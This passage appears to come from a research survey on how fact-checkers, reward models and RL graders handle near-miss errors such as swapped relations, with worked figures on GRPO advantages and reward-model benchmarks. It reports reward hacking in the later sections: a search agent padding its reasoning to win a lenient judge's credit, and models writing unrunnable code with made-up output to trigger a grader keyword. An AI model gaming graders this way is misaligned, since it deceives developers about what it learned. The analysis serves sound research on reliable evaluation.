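Splitting a long answer into separate claims lets the grader check each one alone, so the true sentences around a false one can't distract the grader. For example, "Chain oversaw the animal experiments" is easier to judge by itself than in the fourth paragraph of a fluent answer. The system can then report the share of claims that are supported.

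Splitting answers may improve only slightly on checking them with retrieved documents alone, though. Mishra and colleagues compared how well systems identified sentences with any type of error. FActScore had an F1 of 67.7 on ChatGPT's responses and 71.2 on Llama-2 70B's. When ChatGPT was the checker, with retrieved documents but without splitting, it scored 64.8 and 72.8. FAVA, which was trained on similar errors, scored 79.6 and 80.3. FActScore used older OpenAI models for both splitting and checking, so newer models might benefit more or less from splitting.

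The check in the second step can fail if the search is bad. For the claim "Florey discovered penicillin", a search might return the misleading Nobel Prize citation, while the deciding passage describes Fleming's work in 1928 and may not mention Florey. Mishra and colleagues found that better retrieval improved FAVA's corrections to another model's biographies. The factuality score rose from 42.5 to 44.2 with one retrieved document, to 47.0 with five, and to 50.1 when the documents included the person's own article. Those figures cover all types of error, but the person's own article is also a sensible place to check what that person did.

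An answer can still get a high total score after the check has found an error in it. If one claim in 40 is false and the rest are supported, the answer scores 97.5%. That score is badly misleading when the false claim is the one the question asked about, for the same reason that an additive rubric is.

### How splitting loses a relation

Splitting keeps the relation inside each claim but can drop the relation between claims. Take this answer:

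"Fleming published his findings on penicillin in 1929, after Chain had purified the drug. Florey assembled a team at Oxford in 1939 and oversaw its animal experiments."

A system might split it into four claims:

- Fleming published his findings on penicillin in 1929.
- Chain purified penicillin.
- Florey assembled a team at Oxford in 1939.
- Florey oversaw the team's animal experiments.

All four claims are true, so the answer scores 100%. But Chain purified penicillin about a decade after Fleming's article, not before it. The answer's mistake was the word "after", which none of the claims include.

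FRANK calls this kind of mistake a "discourse link error". In its example, an article describes scientists sequencing the DNA of a virus, identifying possible vaccines and finally running successful trials. The faulty summary puts the trials before the sequencing, so the account is false even though each step is real. An answer can also link real events with a false cause, as in "Chain purified penicillin, which prompted Fleming to publish".

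The older metrics in FRANK had trouble with errors that span several statements, which also include pronouns that refer to the wrong person. FactCC, the best metric for errors within a statement, detected almost none of these errors. The two question-based metrics correlated negatively with them. DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words one by one, did best on this group.

A simple remedy is to write the connection as a separate claim, such as "Chain purified penicillin before Fleming published his findings in 1929", which a search can refute. Checking every pair of claims would be impractical, since 40 claims form 780 pairs. It makes more sense to check only the connections that the answer states with words such as "after", "because" or "led to". This would still miss a wrong order that the answer only implies, for example by telling events out of sequence.

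### Checking triples

Some systems turn each claim into a triple before checking it. "Google bought YouTube" becomes (Google, bought, YouTube), and "YouTube bought Google" becomes (YouTube, bought, Google). The buyer always comes first and the company bought comes last, so a program can compare the buyers in two triples, then the companies bought. If the extraction works, "YouTube was bought by Google" should also produce the first triple, so a correct paraphrase passes even when a word-matching rule would reject it.

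Pagnoni and colleagues tested a simple version on FRANK that extracted triples from the summary and the article and matched them by similarity of meaning. It was relatively good at detecting errors within a statement, which they attribute to its checking the predicate that joins the entities. But its overall correlation with human judgements was only .11, about the same as for word overlap. Tools for extracting triples were much weaker in 2021. Matching by similarity can also undo the benefit of fixed positions, because a triple and its reverse contain the same words.

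Plain triples such as (Fleming, published on, penicillin) and (Chain, purified, penicillin) also leave out the word "after", as the short claims did. They leave out the year too, so a program can't work out the order from the dates.

### A relation graph for long answers

In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to keep this information by adding qualifiers to each triple, such as a date, place or cause, and linking the facts in a graph. The purchase would become (Google, bought, YouTube) with the qualifiers "year: 2006" and "price: $1.65 billion". Each fact has its own point in the graph, linked to its entities and qualifiers, so two facts about penicillin are connected through "penicillin" even if they appear several paragraphs apart.

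Their method doesn't look anything up. It has the model answer the same question five more times and looks for facts on which the answers disagree:

1. A language model extracts the facts from all six answers, and the system builds a graph for each answer.
2. The system looks for facts in the other answers that match each fact in the original. Two facts match if they have the same first entity, a similar relation and at least one kind of qualifier in common.
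3. It compares the second entity and the qualifiers of matching facts. If a fact has no match, a language model checks it separately.
4. A sentence fails if the scores of its facts are too low, and a passage fails if any of its sentences does.

To test the method, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called LHD from machine-written articles about 300 subjects. The articles averaged 644 tokens (words or parts of words), and the prompt asked for many connected facts in continuous prose. Annotators marked every sentence that contained a hallucination, with a chance-corrected agreement of .75.

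In LHD, 60% of the hallucinations were at least three steps in the graph from the relevant facts, compared with 17% in an earlier benchmark of short passages. A reader would often have to connect several sentences to spot one.

The table gives F1 on LHD for Li's full method, versions of it with one part removed, and the best competing method, which uses plain triples.

| Method | Whole passages | Sentences |
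|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Best competing method (plain triples) | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Without the separate check of unmatched facts | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Without a point for each fact | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Without qualifiers | 56.8 | 58.2 |

Removing the qualifiers lowered scores by 9.3 points on passages and 14.2 on sentences, so they clearly matter to this method. But the version without qualifiers did worse than the competing method that uses triples from the start, so the drop doesn't prove that plain triples are bad in general. Even the full method gave the right verdict on only 68% of passages.

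Its advantage was largest for hallucinations where the relevant facts were far apart, with an F1 of 77.5 against 67.2 for the best competing method. For hallucinations one or two steps from the relevant facts, the scores were 67.1 and 65.8, and for those that didn't depend on other facts, both methods scored 62.0. One would hope for this pattern from a graph, but Li and colleagues measured the distances in their own type of graph, which may have favoured their method.

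LHD doesn't label errors by type, so none of these scores is specific to wrong relations. The way it does matching suggests that the graph itself may do little to catch the most basic near misses. "YouTube bought Google" and "Google bought YouTube" have different first entities, so they never match, and the separate language model check has to judge the swap.

A wrong relation that resembles the true one could be worse. The system uses the relation to decide whether two facts match, but then compares them using only the second entity and the qualifiers. Suppose the original answer has Florey discovering penicillin at Oxford, and the other five have him developing it there. If "discovered" and "developed" count as similar, the facts match, and the false claim could get a high score because the drug and the place agree. The network that processes the graph adds some information about relations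 to its representation of each entity, which might lower the score a little, but Li and colleagues didn't train that network.

Asking the same model again can also miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model has learned that Florey discovered penicillin, all six answers may contain that mistake, and a method that looks for disagreement will find none. Retrieved evidence can expose this kind of mistake if it states who did what.

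## Whether reward models rank the right relation higher

An LLM judge can fail an answer, but a reward model only scores it, so the test is whether the correct answer scores higher than one that names the right entity but gives it the wrong relation, and by how much. Reward models learn to score from people's choices between answers, so errors that people overlook can distort the scores.

### From choices to scores

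A reward model predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. Developers fit the model by minimizing its total loss over a set of comparisons. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln σ(d), where d is the score of the answer that people chose minus the score of the one they rejected (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*).

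Suppose a share p of labellers prefers A to B. The average loss for that pair is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

This is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the fitted gap between the two scores is

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to two wrong answers, each compared with the same correct one. The first two percentages, 95% and 60%, are invented for illustration. The last two columns show what happens if greater length or better formatting adds 0.5 to the wrong answer's score.

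| Wrong answer | Labellers who prefer the correct answer | Fitted gap | Gap after the style advantage | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | 95% | ln(19) ≈ 2.94 | 2.44 | 92% |
| Near miss | 60% | ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 | −0.09 | 48% |

The plainly wrong answer still scores well below the correct answer, but the near miss now scores higher than the correct one. More labels of the same quality wouldn't prevent this, because they would only make the estimate of the 0.41 gap more precise. Labellers who caught more near misses would help. If 80% of them preferred the correct answer, the gap would be ln(4) ≈ 1.39, well above the style advantage.

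An advantage of 0.5 is plausible, and means that people would choose the better-presented of two equally correct answers 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, those rates correspond to an advantage of 0.24 to 0.53. Some of the longer answers were presumably also better, so length alone may give a smaller advantage. But the earlier work also found that reward models exaggerate the preference for length in their training data.

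### How RM-Bench tests small errors

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers that differ in small ways. Earlier benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could pick the right one by how polished it was. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers.

For each chat question, GPT-4o first wrote a correct answer. Then, using a prompt with 23 worked examples, it described an error, added the error to the answer and named the words that were now wrong. People checked that the first answer was correct and the second was not. The benchmark's statistics list 129 chat questions, although the text gives 183 as the number that passed the checks.

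Only the chat questions have wrong answers with planted factual errors. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept one correct answer and one incorrect one. For safety, the wrong answer is either a refusal of a harmless request or compliance with a harmful one. The four subjects count equally toward the overall score, so the planted errors determine a quarter of it.

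Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question, in three levels of difficulty:

- In Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

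A reward model gets a comparison right if it scores the correct answer higher by any margin, so Normal accuracy shows whether the error lowers the wrong answer's score. Hard accuracy shows whether the error lowers that score by more than the wrong answer's style raises it. Style isn't perfectly matched in Normal comparisons, since the detailed plain-text answers to chat questions averaged 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when correct. A model that scores longer answers higher is therefore at a slight disadvantage even there.

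Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the planted errors are wrong relations. They print six of the 23 examples from the prompt, and all six add or substitute something that doesn't belong, such as a third cruciate ligament in the knee or Isaac Newton as the author of relativity. If GPT-4o followed these examples closely, most of the errors are wrong entities. If one in twenty were a wrong relation, that would be about six of the 129 questions, and a reward model could get all six wrong and still score 95% on chat.

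### Scores in 2024 and since

The best average in 2024 was 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The same model scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons, so it preferred the wrong answer slightly more often than not when that answer looked more elaborate. Scores had risen sharply by July 2025, when Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of small reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. The best of them is an experimental version that also learned from pairs whose labels the team had reversed.

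| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The 2025 model improved at both detecting errors and not being swayed by style. Its paper doesn't give separate RM-Bench scores for chat, but we can calculate a minimum from the averages. Even if the model scored 100% on the other three subjects, it would need 87.6% on chat to reach its Normal average of 96.9%. The same calculation for Hard comparisons gives a chat score of at least 74%.

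The 2025 model may do less well on other questions. It chose correctly 79.9% of the time on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another set of paired answers. Training on the 26 million pairs doesn't guarantee a high score, since a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on them scored 85.7% on Normal comparisons. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with RM-Bench's questions would inflate the scores.

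Better labels seem to explain part of the gain. In one experiment, the Skywork team started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs labelled by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, a difference small enough to be chance. When the labellers also had detailed guidelines, search engines and help from language models, the average rose to 74.2. These labellers had to search the web for any task that involved checking facts. In an earlier test, adding 12 million pairs that nobody had checked brought almost no improvement.

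The formula would predict this for near misses. Someone who looks up who bought YouTube will almost always prefer the correct answer, so the fitted gap should be large. But the experiment measured general quality, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching false statements.

### Removing the advantage of style

Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias without collecting new data. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs and then used a method called patterning:

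1. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's losses on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench.
2. They calculated a set of weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones.
3. They trained the model again with those weights. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

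The results for chat, where the errors are planted facts, separate style from content clearly:

| Chat accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patterning | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| After patterning | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |

Accuracy on Hard comparisons more than doubled, while accuracy on Normal ones rose by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The model became much less sensitive to style but hardly any better at detecting factual errors. It had already given many of the correct answers a small advantage, but the wrong answer's length or formatting had outweighed that advantage. In the worked example, removing the style advantage would raise the predicted preference for the correct answer over the near miss from 48% to 60%, the level the labels support.

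These figures come from a favourable test, because the team used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result. Accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. Patterning also made the model less accurate on harmless questions that sound alarming, where the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is often a brief refusal. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these questions fell by 44.1 points.

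SteerRM, another method that suppresses a reward model's response to Markdown, had a similar effect. In the results that Wang and colleagues quote, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Normal accuracy by 0.2 points.

Nemotron-340B-Reward gives correctness and verbosity their own scores, but in 2024 its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on the safety questions. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

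### Does written reasoning help?

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to work both with and without this step, which makes it a good test of whether the reasoning helps. The model names the better answer immediately in fast mode, and compares the answers in writing first in slow mode. The table shows the RM-Bench scores of the version based on Qwen3-8B.

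| Subject | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Maths | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Code | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Safety | 93.1% | 94.5% |

Reasoning helped a lot with maths and code but added only 1.2 points on chat, or about 14 of the 1,161 chat comparisons. Other reasoning models had a similar imbalance. BR-RM-Qwen-14B, for example, scored 92.6% on maths and 77.3% on chat.

As with GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with planted factual errors, the likely explanation is that a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it hasn't learned. Written reasoning may still help with a near miss if the model has learned the fact but failed to apply it.

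In fast mode, the model already scored about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons (79.4%, 80.1% and 81.5%). Slow mode improved all three, though it improved Hard comparisons least, so better resistance to style doesn't explain the gains from reasoning. Reasoning helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but mainly where it could work out the answer. Wu and colleagues don't split the chat scores by difficulty.

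Across RM-Bench, reasoning in slow mode corrected fast mode's mistakes on 12.0% of the comparisons and introduced mistakes on another 4.2%. Slow mode took about 27 seconds per comparison, while fast mode took about a tenth of a second.

To save time, Wu and colleagues also built a hybrid that reasons only when its first choice looks uncertain. Across three benchmarks, it used reasoning on 1,459 of the 1,523 mistakes that reasoning could fix. It skipped the other 64 because it was confident in its first choice. It would likewise skip reasoning if it were confident in an answer with the right entity but the wrong relation.

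### Supervising the reasons

A reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to prevent this by training the model on its reasons as well as its choices. They share a lead author and draw on the same four public datasets, so their results aren't fully independent.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model list the differences between two answers before judging them. The model must quote both answers, mark each difference as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria and then compare the answers on each criterion. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial. In training, the model earns a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the reward is larger the more closely its differences and criteria match a reference list.

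This procedure should make a role swap hard to overlook, because "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube bought Google" would appear side by side as quotations. The model still has to identify the true one without a reference answer. The procedure also depends on the answers disagreeing, so if both wrongly say that Florey discovered penicillin, there is no difference to list.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describes STEP-GRM, a method in which the reward model writes its own criteria and decides which answer wins on each, or whether they tie. During training, a separate model judges each criterion without seeing the others or the final choice, and the reward model is rewarded for agreeing with those judgments. This discourages it from picking a winner first and then favouring that answer on every criterion. Training also rewards the correct final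 choice and uses reference criteria as a guide.

Both teams compared their full method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only the right winner:

| RM-Bench average | RightDiff, 8B | STEP-GRM, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| Reward for the right winner only | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| Full method | 76.1% | 74.0% |

Rewarding a model only for choosing the right winner lowered the score in one study and raised it in the other, so its effect on accuracy is unclear, but it made the models' reasons worse in both. On a set of human preferences with written explanations, the share of human reasons that the RightDiff model recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1% with the winner-only reward, even though the model chose the right winner slightly more often. The full method raised the share to 79.6%. In the STEP-GRM study, accuracy on individual criteria fell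 from 58.6% to 54.3% with the winner-only reward and rose to 65.8% with the full method.

Neither paper shows whether its method detects more small factual errors or only reduces the influence of style. Neither reports RM-Bench scores by difficulty or chat scores from before the extra training. After that training, RightDiff's 8B model scored 73.1% on chat and STEP-GRM's scored 71.2%. The RightDiff paper calls its results state of the art, but its RM-Bench average is well below the 88.2% that Wu's model reached in slow mode and the 96.0% of the best Skywork model.

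Even the fast mode of Wu's model scored 82.7% on chat, and all three models started from Qwen3-8B. This shows that a model can do better on planted errors without writing any reasons. It doesn't show that listing differences or criteria does harm, because the models' training data differed.

### Changing only the relation

None of these studies changes only the relation in an answer and reports how much the reward falls. The nearest published example comes from the RM-Bench paper, which gives the scores of one 2024 reward model for three answers about Schrödinger's cat:

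| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The false word lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. If these scores follow the logistic formula, the model predicts that people would prefer the correct answer to the short wrong one 50.2% of the time, and to the long wrong one 45.5% of the time. RM-Bench would count the first comparison as a success despite the tiny margin. The error is a wrong entity, since it replaces one concept with another. This is also a single example, which may have been chosen because it is striking.

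The best comparison of relation errors with entity errors is still the test by Doddapaneni and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo chose between an original answer and an altered one, and it missed negated facts about as often as wrong entities. If reward models behave similarly, wrong relations are no harder for them to detect than wrong entities. But neither that test nor the published RM-Bench examples include role swaps.

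## What training does with credit for near misses

Whether training on a grader's mistake gives the model a bad habit depends less on the mistaken mark than on the marks given to other answers to the same question. The calculation is the same whether the marks come from an answer key, an LLM judge or a reward model.

### One group of eight answers

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers the same question several times and a grader gives each answer a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training, give the formula for an answer's advantage:

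advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model is asked "Which company bought YouTube?" eight times. It answers twice that Google bought YouTube, three times that YouTube bought Google, and three times that Microsoft bought YouTube. A strict grader gives the two correct answers 1 and the rest 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

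| Grading | Correct (2) | Near miss (3) | Plainly wrong (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Half credit for near misses | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Near misses pass | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

When the grader passes near misses, they get the same advantage as correct answers, so the rewards don't favor the true statement. Whichever was more common at the start will probably become even more common, because training reinforces it more often.

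Half credit still slightly reinforces near misses, because a reward of 0.5 is just above the group mean of 0.4375. Partial credit reinforces a near miss whenever it exceeds the group mean, which happens exactly when it exceeds the share of correct answers among the answers that aren't near misses. Here that share is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. If the group had four correct answers, three near misses and one plainly wrong answer, the threshold would be 0.8, and half credit would discourage near misses. The same rule can therefore encourage near misses on hard questions and discourage them on easy ones.

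Giving near misses half credit does less harm than passing them, because a correct answer always gets a larger advantage than a near miss. Suppose a group of eight answers contains seven near misses and one correct answer. With half credit, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each near miss gets −0.38. A grader that passes near misses gives all eight answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

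### The case for partial credit

The best argument for partial credit concerns questions the model never gets right. If all eight answers are wrong, a strict grader gives them all zero and there is nothing to compare. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. If three near misses receive half credit and the other five answers receive none, the near misses get +1.29 and the others −0.77. The model at least learns to name Google, which may make it more likely to produce the correct answer later.

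In such a group, the amount of credit doesn't change the advantage. Giving near misses 0.05 instead of 0.5 shrinks both their distance from the mean and the standard deviation tenfold, so their advantage is still +1.29. Lowering the credit as a precaution therefore protects only the groups that contain a correct answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids this problem. Its advantage would be +0.31 with a credit of 0.5 and +0.03 with a credit of 0.05.

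Strict grading usually seems to favour the right entity, despite another argument against it, that it discourages the right name along with the wrong relation. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, but correct answers contain the name too. In the first group, "Google" appears in two answers with an advantage of +1.73 each and three with −0.58 each, for a total of +1.73. The total is positive in any group with at least one correct and one plainly wrong answer, provided the plainly wrong answers don't contain the name. This sum is rough because the name appears in different positions in the sentence.

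A sensible compromise is to give partial credit only when no answer in the group is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar design for reasoning problems, in which a model scores individual steps only if every answer fails. This design avoided the exploitation that occurred when the step scores were the whole reward.

### Rewards for finding the right entities

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, tested giving partial credit for entities when training search agents, which are language models that look things up over many steps. The process that generated the training questions started with known entities and replaced some of them with vague descriptions. Earlier methods discarded the list of entities once the question was written, but Zhao and colleagues kept it for grading.

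Their method, E-GRPO, gives a correct final answer 1. An attempt with a wrong answer gets

reward = 0.3 × (share of the listed entities it named / highest such share in the group)

An attempt that breaks the required format or runs too long gets 0. Only entities in the agent's written reasoning count, and they must match the listed name exactly.

Zhao and colleagues also use the term "near-miss", but for an attempt that finds some of the right entities before giving a wrong answer. In their example, an agent asked to name the director of a 1997 film correctly identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but gets the director wrong. Its final answer is the wrong entity rather than the right entity with the wrong relation.

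The entity bonus improved accuracy in most tests. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt, as judged by an LLM.

| Model and test | GRPO | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of seven question sets, searching Wikipedia | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| 7B, the same sets, searching the live web | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| 7B, GAIA (general research tasks) | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 7B, BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 6.3 | 9.3 |
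| 30B, GAIA | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 30B, BrowseComp | 12.3 | 12.9 |

The gains were smaller for the larger model. Its 0.9-point gain on GAIA is about one question out of 103. Agents trained with the bonus also made fewer searches and page visits.

Zhao and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on most of the four research benchmarks. They suggest that a large bonus distracts the agent from getting the answer right. The arithmetic for the group of eight is consistent with this, since a credit of 0.3 gives near misses an advantage of −0.16, while 0.5 gives them +0.16. Zhao and colleagues also found that gradually reducing the weight to zero during training made no clear difference.

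The agent also learned to exploit a more flexible grader. In early experiments, an LLM judge decided whether the reasoning mentioned each entity. The agent began to pad its reasoning with phrases that sounded relevant but didn't contain the entities, and the judge gave it credit. Exact matching prevented this, but it can't check what the agent says about the entities it names.

The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where the question describes Karl Weyprecht, who co-led an Arctic expedition on the ship *Tegetthoff*, proposed the International Polar Year and received the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO answered Julius von Payer, the expedition's other leader, and credited him with a key role in international polar science. Its reasoning named the ship and mentioned that Payer might have won the Founder's Medal. E-GRPO would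 have given this attempt a reward of 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for naming two of the three listed entities, if another attempt in the group had named all three.

The experiments do not test for wrong relations. But many questions require the agent to follow a chain of relations to reach the answer, so accuracy would probably have fallen if the bonus had made agents much more careless about relations. The bonus may not help with questions where the relation is itself the answer.

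*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) pairs each training question with a graph of entities and relations, and rewards an agent more for finding entities that are fewer steps from the answer in the graph. This should reduce credit for irrelevant names, but an agent could still find an entity close to the answer and misstate how the two are connected.

### How much random error training tolerates

Suppose a grader passes a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, both at random. A wrong answer then earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − m, so the gap between them is

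1 − f − m

GPT's error rates on the 996 science answers were 10% and 31%. If those errors were random, correct answers would earn an average of 0.59 more than wrong ones, instead of 1 more. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning slows as this gap shrinks, stops at zero and reverses below zero. The kind of error also matters somewhat. In a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

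Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while reversing every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% or more it dropped substantially. The test set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

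Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If 20% of groups are reversed, they push the model in the wrong direction while the other 80% push it in the right one, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. Reversing individual answers was more harmful. The best score was 86.4% with 10% of answers reversed, compared with 89.1% with 10% of whole groups reversed.

Other studies show that tolerance depends heavily on the model and the training setup. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Another study with a different setup found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the more reassuring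 results may not apply widely.

### Why consistent false passes are different

A grader that always passes near misses isn't making random errors. In the group of eight, it passes three of the six wrong answers. A grader that passes half of all wrong answers at random has the same false-pass rate, but the average rewards are different:

| Grader | Correct | Near miss | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
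| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes every near miss and no other wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Being correct still gets more reward than anything else under the first grader, but under the second the model can get full marks by producing near misses. The formula 1 − f − m gives 0.5 for both graders, so it can't distinguish them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, and built specific mistakes into the grader. The table shows how often the trained models were actually correct.

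| False passes during training | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| 20% of wrong answers, at random | 89.7% | 84.0% |
| 50% of wrong answers, at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Every number within 10% of the correct one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Every answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Every answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Marking nearly right numbers as correct hurt training far more than marking a random half of all wrong answers as correct. By about step 50 of 500, the grader was passing almost every wrong answer because the models had learned to get close enough. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, and improvement stalled. Both models still ended well above their starting accuracy of about 20%.

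The "python" rule was worse because it rewarded a bad method. To include the word, the models wrote programs they couldn't run and then made up the output. "Certainly" was less harmful because a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly.

In the same study, accuracy fell further when the grader passed close numbers on only one side of the correct answer, even though fewer wrong answers passed at the start. A grader that accepts overstated roles but not understated ones might likewise push a model towards overstatement. With a model already trained to follow instructions, passing close numbers mostly made accuracy fall during training instead of just levelling off. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce close answers, so the lenient reward gave it little incentive to improve.

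A model that already knows the facts saves no effort by reversing them, since "YouTube bought Google" is no easier to write than "Google bought YouTube". Lenient grading of numbers does offer a shortcut, because getting within 10% of a sum takes less precision than getting it exactly right.

Real graders may also wrongly accept only some near misses. When Egashira and colleagues applied the rule for close numbers only some of the time, it did less harm. Using an accurate grader for one step in ten also mostly prevented the stall.

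Training doesn't always make consistent false passes more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi, the lax tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and the false passes didn't become more common over 800 steps. The survey concludes that the damage depends mainly on whether the model can find and repeat what the grader wrongly accepts. A model can easily swap roles in an answer, but it would have to do so often enough for training to reinforce the error.

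A wrong answer key is another source of consistent errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the keys for maths questions with a model's own wrong answers. Training on only wrong keys lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with correct keys, and making 10% of the keys wrong lowered it by 1.5 points. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made wrong keys look less harmful than they were.

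*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found less harm at low error rates. It replaced answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Results varied at higher rates. Qwen tolerated 70% on maths and science questions but got worse at 50% on graph problems. A few keys that credit Florey with discovering penicillin may therefore do little harm to a model's overall accuracy, though the model could still learn that falsehood from them.

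Developers may not notice this from the rewards. If near misses pass, the reward rises whether the model is learning the right relation or the wrong one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect the errors a grader accepts. They propose checking some answers independently and using the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

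### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can do worse than treat near misses as correct. Under the additive YouTube rubric, the swapped answer with the correct year and price scored higher than the short true one. "Microsoft bought YouTube" would get 20%, for naming one of the two companies. In a group with three of the swapped answers, two of the true ones and three that name Microsoft, the advantages are:

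| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube bought Google in 2006 for $1.65 billion | 0.8 | +1.04 |
| Google bought YouTube | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Microsoft bought YouTube | 0.2 | −1.23 |

Training on this group would reinforce the false answer almost four times as strongly as the true one.

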